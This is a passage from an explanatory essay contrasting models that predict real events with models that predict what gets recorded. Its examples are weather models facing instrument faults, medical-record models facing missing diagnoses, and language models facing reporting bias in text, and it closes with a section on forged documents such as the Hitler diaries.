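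Other ERA5 temperatures, including those higher in the atmosphere, show no jump on these days, and short forecasts from ECMWF's physical model agree with GraphCast. Together with the reporting times, this is strong evidence that ERA5 was wrong.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast largely ignored the fault. This fits event prediction, but it could also fit record prediction, because GraphCast trained on squared error. A record predictor trained that way would forecast the full jump only if it could predict when one would occur. Otherwise it would raise its forecasts slightly every day, just as the traffic model lowered its forecast to 55.2. The false warmth is typically about 3 K, so it should raise the forecasts by 0.22 K at the 2014–16 rate of 7.2% of days, or by 0.13 K at 4.4%, the average over the five periods the researchers sampled between 1980 and 2016. On days without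 the fault, GraphCast's forecasts for the region were 0.14 K too warm.

That is close to what we would expect from a record predictor with little warning of the fault. It could also be chance. The bias is warmer than in 98.8% of similar areas of land, but plenty of other regions have biases just as large in the other direction. The fault is more likely on days when the temperature varies less between day and night. This favors event prediction, because a record predictor could have used that pattern to anticipate the fault. Christensen and colleagues take GraphCast's small response as a hint that it partly detected that the surface temperatures didn't fit the rest of the atmosphere.

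Forecasts started from the faulty 06:00 data were 0.15 K too cold on average six hours later, compared with 0.045 K for forecasts from normal data. So GraphCast discounted nearly all of the false warmth. But a model predicting the weather and a model predicting the ERA5 record should both do this, because ERA5 almost never has the fault at 12:00, so its record for that time matches the weather.

### Models that predict instrument readings

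ECMWF is also developing models that don't use the reanalysis. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes one whose inputs and outputs are all observations from weather stations, balloons, satellites and other sources. It uses the readings from one 12-hour window to predict those in the next, so it is designed to predict records.

GraphDOP seems to have learned about both the weather and the instruments in order to predict readings well. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) examines how it handles satellite instruments that scan from side to side. At the edge of a scan, the instrument looks through more of the atmosphere, which can change its temperature reading by about 10 K. GraphDOP reproduces this effect with a typical error of about 0.2 K at both the centre and the edge. When the researchers set the viewing angle to zero everywhere, the effect disappeared and the pattern of warm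 and cold air became visible.

In the record predictor's formula, setting the viewing angle to zero changed p(R | w, X), which describes the instrument, but not p(w | X), which describes the weather. This is unusually direct evidence that a record predictor can separate the two. It was possible because the viewing angle is one of the model's inputs. If a thermometer has drifted and now reads 1 K too high, the model may have no input that can be changed to remove the error.

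Suppose the temperature at this thermometer will be 20 °C. An event predictor outputs 20. A record predictor outputs 21 if it has learned the drift from the training data or can infer it from recent readings. A model trained on a reanalysis picks up only the part of the drift that gets through the checks. An error of 1 °C is far below ERA5's 7.5 °C limit, so the checks alone may not catch it, though readings from other stations would reduce its effect.

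Lean and colleagues leave open whether GraphDOP can correct systematic instrument errors by itself. According to *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025), its data currently include microwave readings that ECMWF had already corrected using ERA5 and wind estimates that had passed ERA5's quality control. Some of ERA5's errors could therefore reach even a model trained only on observations.

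GraphDOP receives the time and place of each reading it has to predict, so a missing reading is never a target. Unlike a model trained on unmasked METR-LA, it therefore has no zeros from outages in its loss and needs no mask. But as with masked training, the model learns what an instrument would show if it produced a reading, not whether it will produce one.

### When instruments fail or disappear

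If an instrument stops working after a model is trained, the model has to forecast with less information than it had in training. In a 2026 ECMWF technical memorandum, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues tested how losing observations affects the centre's physics-based forecasting system, IFS, and its machine-learned one, AIFS. They removed one type of observation at a time from the analyses, the estimates of current weather that both systems start from.

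Removing data made both systems' forecasts worse, usually AIFS's more than IFS's. For high-altitude tropical winds five days ahead, AIFS's error grew by at least twice the percentage that IFS's did when weather-station and other in-situ data, microwave data or infrared data were removed. Outside the tropics, the largest losses reduced AIFS's forecast skill at day five by only about six hours, less than its lead of half a day or more over IFS.

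In tests before a 2026 upgrade, AIFS also made significantly poorer forecasts from ECMWF's new, more accurate analyses than from the old ones, and ECMWF had to fine-tune it on the new analyses. We would expect this if AIFS had adapted to the errors in the old analyses, although unfamiliar inputs of any kind can make a neural network's output worse.

Models that work directly from observations can be far more fragile. When McNally and colleagues withheld whole classes of instruments from an early version of ECMWF's observation-only system, it lost up to a hundred times as much skill as IFS, according to Bormann and colleagues. The model had been trained with every instrument present and may have relied too much on microwave data. Training it with deliberate gaps might help.

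Long outages in real data seem to do similar damage. *HealDA* (2026) describes a model that estimates the current weather from observations. In its 2022 test data, readings from some satellite instruments were missing for a month at a time, possibly because of a processing mistake, and several sharp increases in error coincided with those gaps. Like METR-LA, HealDA represents an unobserved point as zero, but it also gives the network a marker that identifies the point as unobserved.

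Scattered sensor failures matter much less. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) withheld a random 30% of weather stations from the ObsCast model and found almost no change in its errors. Withholding 50% made the forecasts only modestly worse over 18 hours, because other stations and instruments supplied much the same information.

A model's output where it has no data helps show whether it is closer to a predictor of events or a predictor of records. In one experiment, Lean and colleagues gave GraphDOP only images from two satellites that see the same side of the Earth. Its forecasts for the other side drifted towards average conditions for the time of year. That is a sensible estimate of the weather in the absence of observations, whereas a model trained on unmasked METR-LA would have learned to predict more missing readings after a run of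 missing readings.

Data from an instrument can remain useful after the instrument is withdrawn. McNally and colleagues compared two models, one trained with data from a microwave instrument on the Metop-A satellite and one without. The first made better forecasts in a later period when that instrument supplied no data, so what it had learned from the instrument evidently also applied to readings from others.

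### Two rain forecasts from one model

Models trained on observations have done well in recent comparisons with weather stations. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphDOP's typical error for air temperature near the ground in June 2022 started at 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for IFS at the same resolution. GraphDOP stayed ahead until about day four. Higher in the atmosphere, IFS was better after the first 24 to 36 hours. The temperature result doesn't necessarily mean that GraphDOP predicts the weather itself more accurately, because it is trained to predict station readings, while IFS predicts averages over grid squares.

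A stricter test uses stations left out of the model's training. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that trains on analyses and observations together and has a separate output for each. Its training left out 5% of land stations. At short range, the model's station output scored up to 30% better than WeatherNext 2, an earlier model trained on analyses, and up to 40% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on a standard measure of probability forecasts of temperature. It did only a few percent better at stations it had trained on, so it can't have depended much on the quirks of individual instruments.

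At first, however, this output was strongly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The researchers corrected the bias by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with temperatures taken from the analyses. The station output is therefore partly a forecast of the analysis where real stations are scarce.

WeatherNext 3 also produces two rain forecasts for the same place and time. One is trained to predict IMERG, a widely used NASA estimate of rainfall based on satellites. The other is trained to predict PARDIG, an estimate from a separate AI model that learned to predict readings from a radar in space. Both forecasts come from the same network and inputs, so they differ because of the choice of training target. The IMERG forecast has the lower error when scored against IMERG, but the PARDIG forecast does better against ground-based radar in the United States,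 which neither was trained on.

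## Medical records with missing entries

An event predictor estimates whether a patient has or will get a disease, and a record predictor estimates whether a diagnosis will appear in the patient's file. The file of someone with undiagnosed diabetes can look the same as the file of someone without diabetes, so a missing diagnosis can be harder to mask out than the zero left by a failed traffic sensor.

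### Why entries are missing

Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so sick people have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues compared 10,000 anesthesia patients using the scale on which anesthesiologists rate general health. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). The pattern can begin well before a diagnosis. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) used data from nearly 300,000 Americans. A common blood test for the protein albumin was missing for 32.1% of those who later developed functional impairment and 51.4% of those who did not.

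Missing entries can also be a sign of poor health. *ITU-DESC* (2026) presents a dementia risk score based on UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers. Missing values were more common among people who later developed dementia. The differences were modest for most measures and largest for a memory test, a breathing test and some questionnaire items. One plausible explanation is that people in early decline had more trouble completing these, since UK Biobank did not choose participants for them because of a doctor's concerns.

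One institution's data can also lack critical events because a patient may receive care at several institutions, as Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) point out in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*.

Diagnosis codes are used for billing as well as medicine. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, write that the code for a visit may depend more on reimbursement policy than on why the patient came. They cite a study in which paying practices to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intravenous fluid containing albumin costs more than a salt solution, so patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients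 on salt solution, only the most severe cases get the code. Comparing only patients with the code would therefore make albumin look more effective than it is.

Even a correct code can come late. A diabetes code, for example, gives the date of diagnosis, not the date the disease began. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) examines the problems this delay causes for researchers who use codes to find cases.

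Statisticians classify gaps in data using a distinction Donald Rubin drew in 1976. Data are missing at random if, given what the record contains, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing value. Suppose a clinic tests for diabetes in half of its patients over 50 and a tenth of its younger patients, chosen at random within each group. Older patients have more results, but among patients of the same age, those with results are no sicker than those without.

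Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value even after accounting for the recorded data. This happens if a doctor tests patients for diabetes when they complain of constant thirst but doesn't write the complaint down. Patients with test results are then more likely to have diabetes than untested patients of the same age, and nothing else in their files explains the difference.

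As with masked traffic data, a model trained only on the available results predicts events only if the rest are missing at random. Diagnosis codes are harder to handle because a missing code leaves no visible gap to exclude from training. Unless somebody corrects for this, training treats patients without a code as not having the disease.

### A thousand patients

Take 1,000 similar patients, with invented figures. Over the next year 100 of them will have a certain disease. Doctors will code 60 of these 100, and will also code 5 healthy people by mistake. For each patient, an event predictor outputs 10%. A record predictor outputs the chance of a code:

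0.1 × (60 / 100) + 0.9 × (5 / 900) = 0.065, or 6.5%

Log loss on the codes favors the lower figure, since a model that outputs 10% pays about 0.011 bits more per patient.

At the end of the year, the codes are evidence of who has the disease, but they are not conclusive. A patient with a code has the disease with probability 60/65, or 92%, and a patient without one has it with probability 40/935, or 4.3%.

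Suppose one patient moves to a hospital outside the data at the start of the year. Her risk is still 10%, and so is the event predictor's output. But no code can appear in this data whatever happens to her, so if her file shows that she has moved, a record predictor outputs zero. If a tenth of patients leave this way and their files don't show it, the record predictor has to lower its output for everybody to 5.85%. A long gap in a file would be evidence that the patient has left, so the record predictor should lower its output further for that patient. Healthy people seldom see a doctor, so an event predictor should also lower its estimate somewhat after a long gap, but not to zero.

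Codes may also be missing more often in some groups of patients than in others. Suppose the 1,000 patients belong to two groups of 500, each with 50 sick people, and doctors code 40 of the sick in one group but 20 in the other. If we ignore mistaken codes, the record predictor outputs 8% for the first group and 4% for the second, while the event predictor outputs 10% for both.

Measuring such gaps in real patients requires an independent check. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) checked electronic records of pneumonia against reliable data from an earlier study. A simple search of the records gave roughly the right picture, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

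### What a test order reveals

The fact that a doctor ordered a test can be as informative about a patient as the result. Agniel and colleagues examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. They first looked only at whether a patient had had each test, adjusting for age, sex and race. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was associated with survival three years later. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, including cholesterol tests and others typical of routine checkups.

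The hour of the test also mattered, since doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one.

Agniel and colleagues then compared models that used a test's results with models that used its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, results or timing or both improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of these (68%). Much of that advantage seems to come from the interval between tests. When they modeled single tests, which have no interval, the best single predictor was the hour or day for 118 tests and the result, or a flag marking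 it as high or low, for 126.

An event predictor should use the timing of tests too, because a test at an unusual hour can suggest that a doctor was worried, and a doctor's worry is evidence of illness. But this evidence depends on doctors' habits. If a hospital began testing every inpatient at 4 a.m., a model trained on its old records would overestimate the risk to many of them. Agniel and colleagues warn that even a better model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

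The outcome in this study was itself a record. The researchers had no dates of death and counted patients as alive if the hospitals' files listed them as alive. The hospitals learned of deaths mainly by matching patients' details with a federal death register, so they could overlook a death if those details were missing or wrong.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Hospitals often want to predict illness but have better data on what patients cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs the following year. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra-care program.

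The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These findings can both be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to barriers such as transport and work, and to patients' relationships with doctors, including mistrust and discrimination.

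The count of conditions comes from diagnosis codes, so it is also a record. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than one condition. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings give a partly independent check, but only for patients who were tested. They also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

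The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, to find out how much the choice of target mattered. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
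| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made predictions of cost somewhat less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

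In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions, so it measures the size of the disparity and not how much a new prediction target would reduce it.

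### Generative models of health records

Some newer models learn from patient histories much as language models learn from text. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how they represent diagnoses, medications, laboratory measurements and other entries as tokens and learn by predicting the next token. They are therefore trained to predict records.

One of the best known is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict which diagnosis would next appear in a person's file for the first time, or whether death would come first, and how long that would take. The model outputs a rate λ for every possible next entry, chiefly 1,256 diagnoses and death. If the next entry is j and it appears after a time T,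 the two parts of the training loss add up to

−log λ_j + T · Σ_i λ_i

The first term rewards a high rate for the entry that appeared. The second penalises high rates while no entry appears, whether the person was well or a source of records was missing.

UK Biobank's diagnoses come from questionnaires, general practitioners, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, and not every source was available for every participant. Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had other hospital entries. The predicted rate for septicaemia, or blood poisoning, was eight times higher.

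People who have been in hospital are often sicker, and the researchers accept that some of these associations may be real. But missing sources alone could produce a difference this large. Hospitals supplied 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses, so if a group's hospital data were missing, only about 7% of its cases would be recorded, a fourteenfold difference. Repeating the comparison among people whose hospital data were complete could separate the two explanations. If the ratio stayed near eight, illness would account for it.

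UK Biobank's data also contain no deaths before enrollment, because participants had to be alive to join, and most were between 40 and 70 when they did. One of the researchers told Diagnostics World News (2025) that the model resisted "allowing anyone to die before the age of 40". An event predictor would give a 30-year-old a small chance of dying within the year, while a record predictor for these data should give practically none.

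This pattern could also have distorted what the model learned about the effects of smoking, drinking and weight, which UK Biobank recorded at enrollment. Deaths begin to appear in the data just after these entries do, so a model could learn that recording someone's smoking habits raises their risk of death. Shmatko and colleagues prevented this by moving the entries to random dates, from 20 years before enrollment to 40 years after. They think this probably also weakened the real effects that the model learned for all three. They describe no similar correction for the missing sources, and advise caution in using the model's predictions.

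They also tested the model, without retraining, on registry data from 1.93 million people in Denmark. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. This is good evidence that the model learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. But the Danish test also scored predictions against recorded diagnoses, so it couldn't detect biases that the two countries share, such as doctors' tendency to test the people they worry about. And because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks people, it could be high even if the model underestimated everyone's risk.

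A single blood measurement, HbA1c, predicted later diabetes diagnoses better than Delphi-2M did from a person's whole medical history. HbA1c reflects blood sugar, so it is a more direct sign of the disease than past diagnoses are. Doctors also use it to diagnose diabetes, so it is a good predictor of whether a diagnosis will be recorded.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a much larger effort by Microsoft and the medical-records company Epic. Its researchers trained models on the records of 118 million patients from 310 American health systems, but some patients receive care elsewhere, and their files have gaps before, within and after the recorded events. The researchers trained and tested only on patients with enough visits, and used tokens for the passage of time so that the models could read and generate periods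 without entries.

Both measures make the record easier to predict, but neither recovers what happened during a gap. Rusanov and colleagues warn that selecting patients with many entries may also make the sample sicker than the population.

For most of 18 liver, pancreatic, joint and related diseases, Comet gave more than a quarter of patients at least a 10% risk of the correct diagnosis weeks before they received it. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect tests the patients' doctors were already running. If so, the model was partly predicting how an investigation would end rather than detecting the disease early. For acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly, its predictions were hardly better than chance until the day of the diagnosis. That fits both explanations, because a sudden illness has little warning and doctors have no time to investigate it beforehand.

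Predicting diagnoses further ahead reduces the influence of medical investigations already under way. Delphi-2M's average AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.70 when it predicted ten years ahead, so most of its accuracy must come from something else. That could still be a lasting pattern in what gets recorded, such as regular visits to a hospital that sends its data to UK Biobank.

### When a hospital wants the record

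A hospital planning its staff and beds needs to know how many people will come, not how many are ill. In the example of 1,000 patients, a clinic that treats the disease should expect 65 patients next year, even though 100 people will have it. The 5 healthy people with mistaken codes will need appointments, at least until someone discovers the mistake, but the patient who moved away will not.

Comet was more accurate than models built for the purpose at predicting how many hospital stays, emergency visits and outpatient visits a patient would have in a year. Its largest version predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model.

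Records of hospital visits closely match the visits themselves, because the hospital that admits a patient also makes the entry. Still, Waxler and colleagues left out patients readmitted within a day, since many of these may be transfers or clerical errors. The records would also miss a patient's return to a hospital outside the data. Those missing returns matter to a doctor deciding whether a patient is well enough to go home, though not to a manager counting beds.

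Screening is meant to find people like the 40 patients whose disease nobody has coded, so it needs an event predictor. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that adding up individual predictions could help governments project the burden of disease and find communities whose future needs will go unmet. A record predictor can project how many diagnoses existing services will make, but it will underestimate illness, and therefore unmet need, wherever people have trouble seeing a doctor.

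## Ordinary facts that writers leave out

A medical file can lack a diagnosis because nobody looked for the disease, but writers leave out many ordinary facts because everybody already knows them. Few people bother to write that a friend was breathing or that a banana was yellow.

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked for this gap in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

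They trace the bias to two habits. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what the listener can assume. People also write about what interests others, so being rare isn't enough to get something mentioned. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed but probably not the number of chipmunks killed, and an unusual scratch on someone's arm goes unmentioned because it doesn't matter.

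The gap can be large, as it is for crashes. The table compares Gordon and Van Durme's counts of phrases such as "plane crash" with American crash statistics for 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing vehicles. Still, an event predictor should give about a 1 in 50,000 chance that the next of these crashes involves a plane, while a record predictor should give a 23% chance that the next mention of a crash refers to a plane crash.

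### The color of a banana

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the color of 1% of the yellow ones and 50% of the green ones. If they write about 1,000 bananas, they mention the color of 9 of the 900 yellow ones and 50 of the 100 green ones. Green therefore accounts for 50 of the 59 color mentions, or 85%.

An event predictor gives a 10% probability that a banana in a shop is green. A record predictor completing the sentence "The banana was" with a color gives "green" a probability of 85%. The 85% is reasonable for the banana in the sentence, because a writer who mentions a banana's color is probably describing a green one, but it doesn't apply to bananas in general.

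In the terms used for medical records, the colors are "missing not at random." Anyone who knows how often writers mention each color when it occurs can still correct the bias. Writers are 50 times as likely to mention the color when it is green as when it is yellow, so dividing the odds of 50 to 9 by 50 gives 1 to 9, which is 10% again. Text rarely gives those rates directly, but Gordon and Van Durme point out that it contains clues to what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

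Reporting bias is easier to observe than tampering or a broken sensor because it occurs in ordinary text on almost every subject, so nobody has to build a special dataset or wait for a fault. Word counts give a rough idea of what the record predictor would output, and official statistics often do the same for the event predictor. Those statistics have their own recording processes (a drug survey records what people tell an interviewer), but they don't depend on what writers find worth mentioning.

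Training also penalises event prediction much more heavily here than in the earlier example of instrument faults. If a model assigned green a 10% probability whenever a text was about to name a banana's color, its loss would be 2.2 bits higher per mention than the record predictor's. We should therefore expect a language model's word probabilities to follow frequencies in text. It is less clear whether the model can also give the frequency in the world when asked.

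### What early language models learned

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had each model fill in sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared its scores for 20 actions with how often text mentioned those actions and with lifetime frequencies from published American figures. Mentions of people being murdered were 8.5 times as common in text as mentions of people breathing. The models' scores for being murdered were between 2.5 and 9.7 times their scores for breathing.

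Overall, the models were further from the real frequencies than the text was. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the text counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08 and the other two models 3.77. But this comparison depends almost entirely on thinking, breathing and blinking. People do these things thousands of times a day, yet hardly anyone would complete "The person is" with "blinking". Shwartz and Choi themselves caution that the scores do not represent frequencies. Models also have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones than possible events from impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) offers the related explanation that text contains plenty of unlikely events but almost no impossible ones.

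Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test with colors in *The World of an Octopus*. They asked people to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors. They also counted color words in Google Books, where "green banana" is 4.3 times as frequent as "yellow banana", though some of those books may discuss green bananas as an ingredient. Mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, included a color word 5.6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects that can be any color, such as shirts.

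The colors that text-only models predicted correlated with the book counts at 0.63 on average, but with people's ratings at only 0.40 to 0.43. This is good evidence of record prediction because it compares the same outputs with both the text and an independent check. An earlier color test by Shwartz and Choi couldn't have shown this because it took its correct answers from Wikipedia, where bananas were also most often described as green.

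Training on images helped models capture the colors of objects. Paik and colleagues trained a small network to predict people's color ratings from each model's internal activity, using 311 objects. On other objects, the correlation between the network's predictions and people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and about 0.54 for the best text-only models.

### Changing what people write

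Images help less with facts that captions leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that a typical caption is "at the game today!", which doesn't mention how many people are standing behind the field. They estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, describe where one object is relative to another, and about as few mention what is absent from the picture.

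The researchers had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions to find out whether this was due to the pictures or to the writers. With the instructions from a standard dataset, 2 captions mentioned something absent and 2 placed the scene before or after another event. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The experiment changed p(R | w, X) in the record predictor's formula while w stayed the same, so the difference must come from the recording process.

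Adding data and increasing model size barely helped CLIP-type models with absence, and didn't help them with position or time. Some generative models from 2024 did much better. Several chose the right position over 95% of the time, though the best score on absence was 65%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their makers don't disclose all their training data, so we can't tell from these results whether the models overcame the bias in captions or learned from better captions.

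### Three answers about one coin

The same model can give quite different probabilities for an event depending on how somebody asks. Wagner and Abend's biased coin, from the first section, has a 60% chance of heads, but 75% of written reports about it record "heads". They argue that the probability a model assigns to a word and the probability it states for an event measure different things, even if the model knows everything about the coin.

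| Prompt | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| "I flipped the coin and it landed on" | "Heads" with probability 75%, matching written reports |
| "Guess how the coin will land" | "Heads" with probability near 100%, because it is the best guess |
| "What is the probability of heads?" | "60%" |

Even someone who knows the coin's bias does best by always guessing "heads", so the guesses don't reveal the 60%. Asking for the probability avoids this problem, because the most accurate answer is the probability itself. Wagner and Abend add that a model divides its probability among different wordings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", which makes the probability of any one wording hard to interpret.

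Experiments with coins support their warning about word probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave openly released models 50 versions of a prompt like the first one in the table. Every model favored heads. When the prompt also stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without chat training gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters did about equally badly.

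We would expect a record predictor to prefer heads if "heads" is the more common word in text about coins. Some of the models don't even have a single token for "tails", which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the word was rare in those models' data. It is harder to explain why the models ignored the stated figure, because a good record predictor would use it too. Adding three example flips to the prompt improved the models' probabilities considerably, although even 100 didn't remove the error completely.

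The problem also affects the answers a model gives, even when the prompt contains the correct probability. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) told four models the chance of a 1 and asked for a 0 or a 1, repeating this 100 times for each of 101 probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B's share of 1s was off by 25 percentage points on average when the prompt gave the probability of only one outcome, and by 12 to 16 points when it gave both. Yet the same model was good at judging whether 100 computer-generated flips came from a coin with a given bias. Letting the models reason first didn't reliably help.

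Xiao and colleagues reduced Llama's average error from 20 points to 6 by showing it flips from a fair coin and asking whether to accept or reject each one so that the accepted flips would have the right bias. The prompt supplied the probability, so none of these errors come from a lack of knowledge about the world. Counting a model's answers is therefore a poor way to find out what probability it would state.

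### Does a stated probability escape the bias?

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for the probability. They cite evidence that stated probabilities are better calibrated than token probabilities, and they argue that the remaining errors in stated probabilities are easier to fix. Better knowledge or reasoning would improve a stated probability, but removing a preference for "heads" from the token probabilities would require changing the training data or the loss.

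However, a stated probability is also text. A record predictor would complete "The share of bananas that are green is" with the figure a writer would give, which is often correct because the writer looked it up. An accurate stated probability is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts events, unless the published figures are wrong or don't exist.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of the two methods. The researchers made 169 tasks from ten American datasets on subjects such as health, income, drug use and arrests. In one method, the model answers a question like "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and the researchers read the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". In the other, the model chooses the probability from a list of 5-point ranges, with 0% and 100% as separate options.

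A score of 100 means the model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and a score of 0 means they are no better than a crude baseline, such as giving every answer equal probability. The table shows the best average scores among the openly released models.

| Tasks | Probability of the answer | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic, such as age | 22 | 41 |
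| Two to five characteristics together | 17 | 33 |

Stating the probability nearly doubled the score, as Wagner and Abend would expect, but this doesn't show that the improvement came from escaping reporting bias. The answer to a yes-or-no question is a best guess, so its probability may be too extreme for that reason alone. Chat training can't be the whole explanation, because models without it scored about the same. To measure how much of the improvement came from escaping reporting bias, researchers would need to compare the errors with frequencies in text, as Paik and colleagues did for colors.

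Plečko and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the harder tasks. Both beat the openly released models, but their scores were still low. A forecast that gave everybody the true overall average, regardless of age, sex or anything else, scored 46, and no model did much better than that. Newer models may do better.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models were repeating published statistics. They did best on four datasets, and for three of these (arrests, occupations and college degrees) the exact tables are on government websites. But an indirect test for memorised questions found no link with the scores. On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored zero, it still scored zero when it could search the web, so access to published figures was not enough.

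The harder tasks come closest to testing stated probabilities when the model has no published figure to copy, since few published tables combine as many as five characteristics. Stated probabilities still did better on those tasks, 33 to 17. A stricter test would use a measured but unpublished frequency, on a subject where text is known to be misleading. In the banana example, a model that had corrected for writers' habits would give about 10% green, and one that had not would give a figure closer to 85%.

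It would be best to ask for a numerical probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to expressions such as "unlikely", and that using a larger model doesn't reliably fix this. A reader could therefore misunderstand a model's "unlikely" even if its estimate was right.

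## Forged and false documents

Reporting bias affects which events appear in text, but most of the events that appear did happen. A forger can describe events that never happened. In 1983 the West German magazine Stern paid 9.3 million marks for what it believed were Adolf Hitler's diaries. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper declared them genuine, then said at the press conference for their publication that he had changed his mind. Forensic tests soon confirmed that they were fakes. Konrad Kujau, who sold Nazi memorabilia, had written all sixty volumes.

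If a prompt contains the opening lines of an entry from Konrad Kujau's forged Hitler diaries, a record predictor continues the entry as Kujau would have. If someone asks what Hitler did on that date, an event predictor ignores the entry and uses other evidence.

In the record predictor's formula, p(R | w, X) is the chance that a document contains certain words, given what happened. A real diarist is more likely to mention a meeting if it took place. A forger who invents meetings is equally likely to mention it either way, so p(R | w, X) is the same for every w. Bayes' rule then gives

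p(w | R, X) = p(w | X)

which means that the entry is no evidence about the event at all.

An event predictor has to allow for the uncertainty readers often have about whether a document is genuine. Suppose other evidence gives a 20% chance that Hitler met a certain general on a certain day. A genuine entry would mention the meeting 90% of the time if it took place and 1% of the time if it didn't, while a forged entry would mention it 10% of the time either way. The table shows what an event predictor should conclude from an entry that mentions the meeting.

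| Chance, before reading the entry, that the diary is genuine | Chance that the meeting took place |
|---|---|
| 90% | 92% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0% | 20% |

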